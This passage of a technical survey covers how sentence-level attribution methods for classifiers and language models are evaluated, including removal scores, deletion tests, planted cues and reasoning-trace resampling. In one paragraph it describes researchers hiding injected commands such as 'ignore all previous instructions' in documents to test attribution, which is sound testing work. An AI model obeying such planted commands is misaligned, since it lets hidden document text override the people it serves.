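Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when all the selected sentences are removed together, so a large value is good. Sufficiency is the fall when only the selected sentences are kept, so a small value is good, despite the name. Suppose a classifier returns a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.55 without the selected sentences and 0.80 on those sentences alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. The classifier therefore relied heavily on the selected sentences, which are almost enough on their own to produce the original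 probability.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both depend on how much text the method selects. Selecting the whole document gives perfect sufficiency and, usually, high comprehensiveness. DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, compute each measure at every size, and average the results. Their formula also includes an empty selection, so it divides by six. For sentence scores, fixed numbers of sentences make more sense than percentages, because 1% of a 36-sentence document is less than one sentence. If deleting the top one, two, three and five sentences lowers the probability by 0.20, 0.35, 0.38 and 0.40, the average comprehensiveness is 0.33. Other researchers choose other sizes, so values from different papers are rarely comparable.

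DeYoung and colleagues also report both measures for words ranked at random, because deleting half of a text can change a classifier's output whichever words are removed. On film reviews, the random ranking had a comprehensiveness of 0.058, attention 0.129 and LIME 0.187. Attention agreed better with the human marks than LIME did, so the two standards rank these two methods in opposite orders. On full trial reports, no method scored above 0.046, but the classifier there had an F1 score of only 0.43, and the output of a model that has barely learned its task changes little whatever is deleted.

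### The circularity objection

If $E$ contains a single sentence, its comprehensiveness is $p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus s_i)$, which is its removal score. The sentence with the highest removal score therefore has the highest comprehensiveness in the document. Leave-one-sentence-out selects that sentence, so another method can at best tie with it by choosing the same one. The outcome of the comparison is therefore known in advance, although the comprehensiveness itself may be close to zero.

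Ju and colleagues make this objection to deletion tests in general. They argue that such a test is itself a way of scoring importance, so it measures how similar two scoring methods are, not how faithful either one is. To show this, they compared three methods on a BERT classifier of film-review sentences. One deletes each word, another averages over BERT's suggested replacements, and the third, HEDGE, scores a group of words by replacing all the others with padding symbols. Higher is better in every column, and the columns use different scales.

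| Method | Test deletes top words | Test replaces top words | Test pads low-scoring words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word deletion | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Word replacement | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that alters the text in the way most similar to how the method alters it. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using such tests to compare methods.

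The objection is weaker when several sentences are deleted together, because removal scores only measure the effect of deleting one at a time. Suppose two sentences about the museum both state the decisive fact. Each scores 0 because the other remains when it is deleted, so a remark about families that scores 0.05 ranks above both. The top two sentences therefore include the remark and at most one of the copies. Deleting them lowers the probability by about 0.05, whereas deleting both copies might lower it by 0.40.

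Removal scores can also miss the most influential pair of sentences when some sentences work only together. If A and B jointly add 0.40 to the classifier's output and C independently adds 0.10, the scores are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.10, so the method selects A and B. Deleting that pair lowers the output by 0.40, but deleting A and C lowers it by 0.50, because B has no effect without A.

A sufficiency test, which runs the classifier on the selected sentences alone, can expose a failure even when only one sentence is selected. Removal scores don't test this, and a sentence can be necessary for a prediction without being enough to produce it.

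*ContextCite* tests leave-one-out on language models that write answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted the one, three or five top-ranked sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the model's original statement fell. They call leave-one-out an "oracle" when only one sentence is deleted, meaning that its result is the best possible, so another method could have beaten it only when three or five sentences were deleted.

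A method can also use the test itself to choose its explanations. In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) collect candidate selections for each text from several scoring methods, mask each one, and keep the one that changes the model's output most. On all four of their datasets, the chosen selections were significantly more comprehensive than those of any single method. This was almost inevitable, since comprehensiveness also measures how much the output changes without the selection. The chosen selections were also significantly more sufficient in 18 of 24 comparisons, which is better evidence because they were not chosen for sufficiency.

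### Searching for the best possible score

In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) extend the objection by asking why, if comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, we shouldn't search directly for the explanation that scores best.

They combine the two into one target, comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over every selection size from no words to all of them. The search builds a ranking from the top:

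1. Try each word as the most important one, and compute how much it contributes to the target.
2. Keep the best 100 partial rankings.
3. Extend each of them by every word not yet ranked, and again keep the best 100.
4. Continue until every word has a rank, then return the best ranking.

The search works because it can evaluate a partial ranking. The contribution of the top five words, for example, depends only on which five they are. Zhou and Shah ran the search on a RoBERTa classifier of film-review sentences, which average 19 words.

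| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Word removal | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 |

Word removal does far better than chance. It is slightly ahead of LIME when only the top word is deleted, but well behind when deletion continues until the decision flips. Deleting the top word flipped the decision in 26.4% of sentences with word removal and 25.5% with LIME. Deleting words in order of importance until the decision flipped took 40.6% of the words with word removal and 28.1% with LIME. Repetition would produce this pattern. In Zhou and Shah's example, "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", no single deletion matters much.

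A search could exploit the measure without finding better explanations. Zhou and Shah checked the search's rankings on measures it had not optimised and found them competitive on most. They also added random noise to the rankings. If the high scores had depended on unusual combinations of words, a little noise should have lowered them sharply. They fell only slightly faster than those of other methods and stayed the best. These checks are reassuring, but they also delete words from the texts given to an ordinary classifier, so some of the advantage could still come from the model handling shortened texts badly.

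Zhou and Shah answer the charge of circularity by arguing that definitions and tests are interchangeable. Any test defines an ideal explanation, the one that scores highest, and any explanation method defines a test on which it would score highest. On this view, choosing a measure means choosing a goal, so a developer who wants the three sentences whose joint deletion lowers the probability most should search for them directly, and needs no further proof that they are the right answer. The circularity does harm only when someone uses the result to support a different claim, such as that the model reasoned from those sentences.

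Even if the search kept only one partial ranking at each step, it would need about 1,300 runs of a decision model for a 36-sentence document, compared with 37 for removal scores. Stopping after ranking three sentences would reduce this to about 210.

### Human evidence on the same tests

In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan applied these measures to the evidence that people had marked in six datasets, and the evidence often scored poorly. With RoBERTa, the most accurate of their four kinds of model, deleting the marked text lowered the predicted label's probability by an average of only 0.3 to 0.5. On five of the six datasets, the marked text was less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest, which are much simpler models.

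The annotators are partly to blame. In one online comment, they marked one personal attack and missed another. The marked attack was fully sufficient for the model's prediction, but deleting it lowered the predicted probability by just 0.001. In other cases, the model failed to use evidence that should have been enough. People marked the words showing that a man who "sits" on a couch is not lying on it, but the model gave its original label little probability when it received only those words.

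The measures themselves can also mislead. A classifier of personal attacks may answer "no attack" even for an empty text. Any selection is then nearly sufficient for that label, including a selection of nothing. Carton and colleagues correct for this by running the model on an empty input, written $\varnothing$, and dividing by the difference the whole text makes. Their formulas amount to

$$\text{normalised comprehensiveness} = \frac{p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus E)}{p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid \varnothing)}, \qquad \text{normalised sufficiency} = \frac{p(\hat{y} \mid E) - p(\hat{y} \mid \varnothing)}{p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid \varnothing)},$$

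with both limited to the range from 0 to 1. High values are good for both, because they reverse the direction of sufficiency.

If the classifier that returned 0.90 on the full text, 0.55 without the selected sentences and 0.80 on those sentences alone returns 0.50 without a document, its normalised comprehensiveness is 0.35/0.40 = 0.88 and its normalised sufficiency is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. A second classifier might also return 0.90 on the full text and 0.80 on the selection, but 0.78 without a document. Its raw sufficiency is the same 0.10, but its normalised sufficiency is only 0.02/0.12 = 0.17, because the selected sentences add 0.02 to the score and the full document adds 0.12.

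Normalising removed an apparent difference on the FEVER claims, where deleting evidence had seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones. But the formulas divide by zero if the model returns the same output, such as 0.90, with and without the document. They also rely on the model's output for an empty document, which is a very unusual input for a classifier. Carton and colleagues also found that the scores kept changing during training after accuracy had settled, so two equally accurate versions of a model can give different results.

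A model can become less confident without making worse decisions. On MultiRC, the model's confidence fell by an average of 0.15 when it received only the marked sentences, but its accuracy rose, presumably because the irrelevant sentences had led to errors.

Carton and colleagues add a way to tell repetition from dependence. They move a growing random share of the selected words back to the rest of the text and recompute sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If the selection stays sufficient while its comprehensiveness falls sharply, it contains repetition, because either the words kept or the words moved back are enough to support the prediction. If it quickly stops being sufficient but stays comprehensive, its parts work only together. Evidence in film reviews showed repetition, while evidence in MultiRC showed more dependence. A developer could run the same test on the five sentences with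 the highest removal scores.

### Predicting the effect of random deletions

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency look only at the top of a ranking. The linear datamodeling score, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues adapted from research on training data, covers all the sentences. It checks whether the scores predict the model's output when random groups of sentences are missing. For each of $M$ shortened texts, let $v_{j,i}$ be 1 if text $j$ contains sentence $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $a_i$ be the importance score of sentence $i$. The prediction for text $j$ is the sum of the scores of the sentences it contains, and

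$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{p(\hat{y} \mid v_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{M},\; \Big\{\sum_i a_i v_{j,i}\Big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the predictions put the shortened texts in the right order and about 0 if they are no better than guesses.

The table applies this to the removal scores from the museum document (0.30, 0.05, 0.00 and −0.04), with invented outputs.

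| Sentences kept | Predicted (sum of scores) | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 3 and 4 | −0.04 | 0.40 |

The predictions swap the top two texts but rank the others correctly, which gives a score of 0.8. Only the order counts, so doubling every prediction would not change the score.

Removal scores can fail this test because they are measured with one sentence missing but used to predict the classifier's output with many missing. For example, when a text states a fact twice, the sum of the scores can't distinguish losing one copy from losing both. ContextCite has an advantage here because it fits its scores to random deletions.

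*UltraBERT-JEV* (Mohapatra, 2026) reports this measure alongside agreement with human evidence for a decision model with 380 million parameters that, like BERT, reads text in both directions. Mohapatra added a small network, the evidence head, that predicts which sentences people would mark as support for the chosen option. In four of the training datasets, people had marked evidence, and the evidence head learned from their marks. For other questions, a language model proposed sets of sentences, and Mohapatra kept the set with the best combination of necessity and sufficiency.

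The comparison covers 889 questions with marked evidence. For each marked sentence, average precision computes the share of sentences ranked at or above it that are marked, then averages these shares. For example, if the two marked sentences are ranked 1st and 4th, average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.

| Method | Average precision | Top sentence marked | LDS | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
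| Average attention | 0.25 | 14% | 0.09 | 0.07 s |
| Learned attention weights | 0.33 | 23% | 0.15 | 0.07 s |
| ContextCite | 0.41 | 44% | 0.64 | 1.86 s |
| Evidence head | 0.55 | 54% | not measured | 0.07 s |

ContextCite predicts the model's responses much better than the attention methods do, but the evidence head is best at finding what people marked. Most of that lead comes from training on human labels, since a head trained on them alone reached 0.53. The lead is also limited to two of the four datasets, and on contracts ContextCite is well ahead (0.52 against 0.28).

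Mohapatra trained the head without changing the rest of the model, so the model would make the same decisions without it. The sentences the head picks may be the ones the model used, but its training doesn't ensure this. Mohapatra says the evaluation does not treat the head as an explanation of the model's decisions. Mohapatra also did not compute the head's linear datamodeling score, so the results can't show that it is less faithful than ContextCite. Based on these results, a developer who chose a method by average precision alone would pick the head, even though nobody has measured its faithfulness. The comparison did not include removal scores.

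### Planting a cue in the training data

All these tests infer the model's reasons from how its output changes when the text is altered. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a model to use a chosen cue, so the researchers know what the importance scores should highlight.

1. Choose a cue. The simplest is a made-up token whose presence determines the label. In harder versions, the token counts only if another token is also present, or the order of two tokens decides.
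2. Copy some real texts, insert the cue at random positions, and give each copy the label that the cue dictates, whatever the text says.
3. Add these copies to the original training data, making it 20% larger, and train a classifier on the mixture.
4. Test it on texts that all contain the cue. Accuracy near 100% shows that it learned the rule. A classifier trained on the original data alone should do no better than chance, which shows that nothing else in those texts gives the label away.
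5. Compute importance scores and check whether the cue comes out on top.

Their classifiers passed both checks. Those trained on the mixture were at least 99.7% accurate, and the others were 50% accurate. The table gives the share of cue tokens that each method ranked at the top for long film reviews. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text word by word.

| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
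|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

A method's success with one token does not reliably predict its success with two, and the best method for BERT is among the worst for the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues did not test removal scores, and because results vary this much, it is risky to guess how removal scores would perform from the results of other methods.

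Zhou and Shah included word removal in a similar experiment. They gave film-review sentences random labels, so the original words couldn't predict them, and then planted cues that matched the labels. With a single planted word such as "terrible", word removal found the cue every time. With a planted sentence such as "A total waste of time", it ranked 72% to 79% of the sentence's words at the top, depending on whether both labels had cues. When the cue was spread over about a quarter of the words, it found only 40% of the cue words, compared with 27% to 28% for a random order. Deleting one of many cue words leaves the others for the classifier to use.

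The middle result is hard to interpret because the classifier may have needed only "waste", in which case low scores for "A" and "of" would be correct. Deleting the whole planted sentence would avoid that problem, but Zhou and Shah scored individual words, so they did not test sentence removal either.

For removal scores, the result of a planted-cue test depends heavily on which documents are chosen. Suppose a planted sentence changes a decision from "not supported" to "supported". Deleting it restores the original document and decision, so its removal score equals the change that planting it caused, and it will almost certainly rank first. But if the document would have been judged "supported" anyway, deleting the planted sentence doesn't change the decision, and its score is near zero even if the model did rely on it. A useful test would include both kinds of document, along with cues that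 appear twice.

Researchers can also test faithfulness by planting instructions, which requires no retraining. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid commands in documents, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, and ContextCite ranked the command first more than 95% of the time. Removal scores should also easily detect commands that change the answer.

Researchers can also test the method on a model simple enough that they can see directly how it reaches its decisions. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, used logistic regression, which gives every word a fixed weight and adds up the weights. Removing words one at a time recovers the true ranking. This confirms that the method works when each part of a text contributes independently, which few people doubted.

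### Asking people to predict the model

Nguyen also tested explanations on people. Crowdworkers saw a text with the 10 or 20 most important words highlighted and guessed the classifier's label, which was sometimes wrong. The texts were film reviews and newsgroup posts about Christianity or atheism, and the classifier was a small neural network. The table shows the share of guesses that matched the classifier's label.

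| Highlighted words | Film reviews | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.2% | 61.6% |
| LIME, 500 samples | 79.8% | 74.0% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 85.1% | 76.1% |
| Gradients | 85.1% | 79.0% |
| Word removal | 86.8% | 74.4% |

Word removal did about as well as the best alternatives on film reviews and slightly worse on newsgroup posts. Nguyen did not test whole sentences.

The most informative texts are those the classifier got wrong, because a worker who labels the text just by reading it will guess the classifier's label incorrectly. When the classifier mistook a positive review for a negative one, workers guessed its label correctly 35.5% of the time with ten random words highlighted and 78.1% with words chosen by word removal. As Nguyen replaced more of the highlighted words with random ones, the workers' accuracy fell steadily.

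Workers' guesses were only moderately related to deletion tests. The correlation between the fall in probability and the share of correct guesses was 0.29 to 0.37 for film reviews the classifier got wrong, about 0.15 for those it got right, and slightly negative for newsgroup posts correctly labelled as positive. An accurate explanation can still confuse people. In one review, word removal highlighted "quentin" and "clint", which the classifier had learned to associate with praise, but most workers guessed wrong because the names meant nothing to them.

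An unfaithful explanation can also pass a test in which people guess the classifier's label. A program given the classifier's label could pick the sentence in the document that most strongly suggests that label to a human reader. People shown this sentence would guess the label easily, even if the classifier did not use that sentence. The test therefore measures whether an explanation communicates the decision, not whether it shows how the classifier reached it.

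A test that asks people about a text the classifier has not yet judged would be harder to pass in this way. In the deposit case, people could see the sentence that mentions both the Northfield court and the missed deadline, then predict the decision for the same summary with a different court. Most would expect the tenant to win again, and many of them would be wrong if the classifier relied on the court's name.

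## Do removal scores work for language models that write their answers?

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a removal score can measure the change in the probability of one label. This is harder with a language model that writes its answer, because it can return any text. If a user deletes a sentence from the document and asks again, the new answer may differ in wording, meaning or both, so there is no obvious pair of numbers to subtract. To avoid this problem, researchers usually have the model write one answer and then keep that text fixed.

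### Scoring a fixed answer

Let $q$ be the question, $x$ the document and $r$ the answer that the model wrote. The model gives a probability for each next token, so the log-probability of the whole answer is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log p(r \mid q, x) = \sum_t \log p(r_t \mid q, x, r_{<t}),$$

where $r_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The removal score of sentence $i$, as *AttriBoT* defines it, is the fall in this sum when the sentence is missing:

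$$d_i = \log p(r \mid q, x) - \log p(r \mid q, x \setminus s_i).$$

During scoring, the model reads its original answer after each shortened document instead of writing a new one. It can process a finished answer in one pass, whereas writing an answer takes a pass for every token.

Suppose a visitor asks what children pay at the museum, and the model answers "Children under 16 enter free". The answer's log-probability is −1.2 with the full document and −6.0 without the first sentence (invented figures). The first sentence's score is the difference, 4.8, which means the model is about 120 times less likely to give this exact answer without it.

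The score doesn't show what the model would have written without the sentence. A score of 4.8 is compatible with "Nothing, if they are under 16", which means the same as the original answer, but also with "Children pay 12 euros" or a statement that the document doesn't give a price. With two labels, the alternative is clear because any probability that one label loses goes to the other. To find out what a language model would write, a developer has to let it answer again without the sentence, preferably several times, and compare the meanings.

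The fall in an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so in a long answer a slight drop on each of 200 tokens can outweigh a large drop on one crucial number. Dividing by the number of tokens makes answers of different lengths comparable, but it also dilutes the effect on that number.

Scoring the sentences of an answer separately creates another problem. Suppose the answer continues, "A couple with two young children therefore buys two tickets". The model has already written that children enter free, so it can predict this second sentence well even if the museum's rule is missing from the document. The rule then gets a low score for the second sentence, even though the conclusion depends on it.

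### Facts the model already knows

Language models store many facts in their weights during training. If a model has already stored the height of Mount Everest, deleting the sentence that gives it from a document barely changes the probability of the model's answer. Deleting repeated sentences together helps when a document states a fact twice, but it fails here because the copy in the weights remains.

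Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether removal scores can separate answers drawn from the document from answers drawn from memory. They needed to know the source of each answer independently of any score, so they changed the facts:

1. Give the model a question and five retrieved passages, and have it write an answer with citations.
2. Find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
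3. Replace it with a false one everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
4. Ask again. If the new answer contains the false number, count the original as drawn from the passages. If it repeats the true number, count it as drawn from memory.

For example, they changed the passages to date the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but one model still answered 1037 and cited passages that no longer contained that year. The same model followed its edited passages when asked when the first iPhone came out, and answered 1967.

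Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of answers came from memory. The four largest models still cited a passage in 89% to 100% of these answers. The table shows how well several measures separated the two kinds of answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Measure | Average AUROC | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Change at the disputed number when all passages are removed | 0.788 | 0.697–0.877 |
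| Change over the whole sentence when all passages are removed | 0.699 | 0.619–0.751 |
| Largest fall when one passage is removed | 0.613 | 0.541–0.667 |
| Whether any passage supports the statement, judged by a separate model | 0.514 | 0.452–0.553 |

The third row is a removal score for passages rather than sentences. Its highest value, 0.667, comes from a model that gave only six answers from memory. The researchers ran ContextCite on one model, where it scored 0.507 with 64 random deletions per statement, so the extra runs did not help.

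Abbas and colleagues attribute the weak result to deletion, which removes a passage's support for every possible date at once, so the model never has to choose between the passage and its memory. If other passages or the weights supply the same date, the removal score is small whichever source the model used. Substitution makes the passage disagree with the model's memory, so the model has to choose between them.

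In their most useful breakdown, a model with seven billion parameters could produce the right number without any passages for 220 of 425 statements, but it followed the edited passages for 191 of those 220. So the model's ability to produce the right number unaided is weak evidence that it answered from memory. Among the 220, the best measure in the table reached an AUROC of only 0.651. A removal score is likely to be low for most of these statements, even where the model would have followed a different passage.

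The memory labels also have a weakness, because they depend on how far the false number is from the true one. This model's memory rate was 4.6% when a year was moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it was moved by 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects an absurd date may still have read the true one from the original passage. So the test partly measures resistance to implausible text, and some of the poor separation could come from the labels.

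Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, controlled what three open models knew by fine-tuning each one on a set of cybersecurity documents. They computed scores before and after fine-tuning. Each of their 1,987 multiple-choice questions came with six passages, three from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents not used in fine-tuning.

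After fine-tuning, the three methods based on the answer's log-probability tended to give lower scores, and the rankings changed. For the approximate removal scores from *AttriBoT*, agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning was only 0.34 to 0.47, on a 0-to-1 measure that gives most weight to the top ranks. The researchers also used the scores to guess which passages came from the fine-tuning documents, but no method did better than 52%, where chance was 50%.

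Trinh and colleagues treat the falling scores as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the fact. This objection is fair if users read the scores as a measure of support. But a lower score is correct as a measure of influence, because deleting the passage now has less effect. In practice, an irrelevant passage and a supporting passage whose content the model already knows can both score near zero, so users cannot tell them apart by score alone.

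The result on guessing the source is harder to interpret because another language model selected the passages for relevance, and a relevant passage may not have affected the answer. If many of the unfamiliar passages didn't help, their low scores were correct, and no threshold could have separated them from the familiar ones.

Deletion tests don't reveal any of this. *AttriBoT* scored 0.75 to 0.94 on the linear datamodeling score across three other datasets, but that test only checks whether scores predict the effects of further deletions on the same model. A score of zero for a supporting sentence passes if deleting the sentence has no effect. Running the model once without the document is more informative. If the answer stays about as probable, low removal scores are little help in identifying which sentences support it.

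### Finding unsupported sentences in an answer

The same sensitivity can help to check an answer. A sentence that the model based on the document should become less probable when the document is missing, while an invented sentence should change less. Bouke built a detector on this idea. For a sentence $y$ of the answer, it computes the average fall per token when the whole document $x$ disappears:

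$$\text{gap}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t \in y} \big[\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \varnothing)\big].$$

The detector flags sentences with a small gap, which takes two runs and no training. A different model from the one that wrote the answer can compute the gap, so the detector also works on text from closed models. Five more runs, each leaving out a different fifth of the document, identify the part whose removal hurts a sentence most. The detector shows that part as possible support for the sentence.

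Bouke compared the detector with other tools on three benchmarks. RAGTruth contains summaries, descriptions of data and answers to questions, TofuEval contains meeting summaries, and RAGBench contains short answers to factual questions. The table gives the AUROC for separating unsupported sentences from supported ones. The second row shows the results for a small classifier that also uses the other removal measures, the model's confidence and the sentence length.

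| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap alone, no training | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Gap with other measures, trained | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| AlignScore (trained fact-checker) | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck (trained fact-checker) | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Prompted language model as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

Trained fact-checkers and the judge are more accurate on the first two benchmarks. The detector's main advantage is that it needs little computation. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, it uses about one forty-seventh of the judge's computation and still scores 0.717 on RAGTruth. But MiniCheck scores 0.831 with less than twice the computation of that small version, so a developer who can use a trained fact-checker has little reason to prefer the detector.

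Deleting parts of the document added little to detection. The gap alone scored 0.745 on RAGTruth, and adding all the partial-deletion measures raised the score only to 0.763. The deletions were more useful for finding the part of the document that supports a sentence. Three annotators examined the selected part for 120 supported sentences. They judged that it fully supported the sentence in 58% of cases and at least partly supported it in 82.5%.

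Bouke names several reasons the detector can fail besides the side effects of shortening a text. An invented sentence on the document's topic may lose probability after a deletion just because its vocabulary becomes less expected. Deleting one part at a time can miss support that is repeated or spread over several parts, and the model's stored knowledge can make a supported sentence look unsupported. Bouke blames stored knowledge for the poor results on RAGBench, although he also had to cut off the text in about a quarter of its cases.

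### Making long documents affordable

Removal scores need one model run per sentence, and the documents given to language models can be very long. *AttriBoT* combines four ways to reduce this computation and was tested on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

| Shortcut | Saving | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse stored results for the text before the deleted sentence | 2 times in theory, about 1.6 in practice | Almost none |
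| Score whole paragraphs, then only the sentences in the best ones | Up to the number of sentences per paragraph | Any important sentence in a discarded paragraph |
| Score with a smaller model from the same family | About 9 times with 8 billion parameters | Correlation with the large model's scores of 0.94, or 0.88 with 1 billion |
| Shortlist with the smaller model, then rescore with the large one | Similar on very long documents | A shortlist of ten missed about 15% of the standout sentences |

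The first shortcut works because these models read from left to right. Their internal results for a token depend only on the text up to that point, so deleting the thirtieth sentence leaves the results for the first 29 valid. The second relies on a paragraph's removal score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores; the correlation between the two was 0.97 on HotpotQA. For a document with ten paragraphs of four sentences, a developer could delete each paragraph in turn, keep the two with the highest scores, and then delete each of their eight sentences in turn. That takes 18 deletions instead of 40, and the model reads a much shorter text for the last eight.

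Together, the shortcuts made scoring more than 300 times faster but reduced agreement with human-marked evidence on HotpotQA by about 10%. Agreement with the large model's own exact scores fell further, and that is the loss that matters for explaining the large model.

Repetition and stored knowledge limit two of these shortcuts. If two paragraphs state the same fact, the method may discard both before it scores their sentences. A smaller model may also have learned fewer facts than the large one. It would then score a sentence too high because it depends on that sentence and the large model doesn't. The high correlations suggest this is uncommon on HotpotQA, but they are weaker evidence for documents full of well-known facts.

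*Learning to Attribute with Attention* presents AT2, a method that predicts the effect of deleting a sentence instead of deleting it and measuring the change. AT2 scores each sentence by a weighted sum of attention, much like the Jevidence probe. Training takes about 64,000 runs, 32 for each of 2,000 examples. After that, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of a single run, however many sentences the document has.

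On two open models, AT2 performed about as well as surrogates fitted separately to each example using many deletions. It did about as well when trained on general instructions as when trained on the task itself. But AT2, like ContextCite, learns from texts with a random half missing, so its scores can differ greatly from the effect of deleting one sentence from the full document. It also needs access to the model's internals, as the probe does.

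None of these shortcuts guarantees a maximum error. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, offer such a guarantee under an assumption about the model. They give each sentence a dial $w_i$, which runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed) and works by gradually blocking attention to the sentence. The answer's log-probability then becomes a smooth function $\phi(w)$ of all the dials, which they expand around the full document:

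$$\phi(w) = \phi(0) + T^{(1)}[w] + T^{(2)}[w, w] + T^{(3)}[w, w, w] + \ldots$$

The first term after $\phi(0)$ contains the effect of turning each dial slightly, and the later ones describe curvature and interactions between sentences. The method works in three steps:

1. Compute the first-order effects of all sentences exactly, with one backward pass through the model.
2. Turn all the dials in random combinations and use the model's derivatives to estimate the higher terms for every sentence at once.
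3. Estimate which sentences have the least certain results, and remove those individually.

The assumption, called stability, is that the terms shrink quickly:

$$\lVert T^{(r)} \rVert_F \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r} \quad \text{for every } B > 0 \text{ and } r \ge 1.$$

The left side combines the sizes of all effects of order $r$, and $\alpha(B)$ must not grow with document length. A long document therefore can't contain many sentences with large effects, so only a limited number have to be removed individually.

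Under this assumption, the algorithm estimates every removal score to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, with 99% probability, using on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ model calls, regardless of the number of sentences. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access can reduce the number of calls by more than a constant factor. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the bound by about 14, and each call takes more computation than an ordinary run because it also computes higher derivatives.

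Their experiment is only a proof of concept. They used a model with one billion parameters and a prompt with 12 passages, one of which contained the answer. They calculated the exact effect of removing that passage and estimated the effects of removing the other 11, whose higher-order terms shrank, as assumed, over the four orders they measured. They did not show that the assumption holds for long documents with many relevant sentences, and they note that 12 ordinary deletions may be faster at this size. Blocking attention also differs from deleting text, so the guarantee applies to slightly different scores.

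Some closed models return only text, without probabilities. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network on such a model's prompts and responses to judge which prompt sentences fit which response sentences. A second network learns from the first to select influential sentences without further queries to the original model. This method doesn't directly measure the effect of removing a sentence, and the researchers describe the result as observational rather than causal. A prompt sentence can fit a response well even if the model would have written the same thing without it.

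### Sentences in the model's own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer may want to know which sentences in it determined the answer. Deleting a sentence from the finished text is a poor way to find out. Suppose a model writes "I should convert this number to decimal first" and then does the conversion correctly. If someone deletes only that sentence, the conversion is still in the text, so the final answer stays about as probable. The sentence scores near zero, even though it led the model to do the conversion.

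Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore let the model write everything after the sentence again:

1. Keep the reasoning up to and including sentence $S_i$, have the model continue 100 times, and record the final answers.
2. Cut the reasoning just before $S_i$ and have the model continue 100 times from there, so that it writes some other sentence $T_i$ in that place.
3. Keep only the continuations in which $T_i$ differs in meaning from $S_i$, since the model often writes nearly the same sentence again.
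4. Compare the two distributions of final answers.

If $A$ is the final answer with the original sentence and $A'$ the answer with a replacement, the importance of the sentence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\, p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \,\big\|\, p(A) \,\big],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are the same. If the model answers "19" in 80% of continuations with the original sentence and in 40% with a different one, and "20" otherwise, the importance is 0.38.

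This also solves the problem of the fixed answer, because the model can reach any conclusion. But it requires the model to generate a lot of text. The 20 pieces of reasoning that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, so scoring every sentence in one of average length would take roughly 14,400 continuations.

They used a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters on ten difficult mathematics problems. In one, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model began working towards an answer of 20. The right answer is 19, because the first digit, 6, is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. In its thirteenth sentence, the model switched to converting the number to decimal. Up to that sentence, continuations were increasingly likely to end in the wrong answer, but continuations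 that included it were much more often right.

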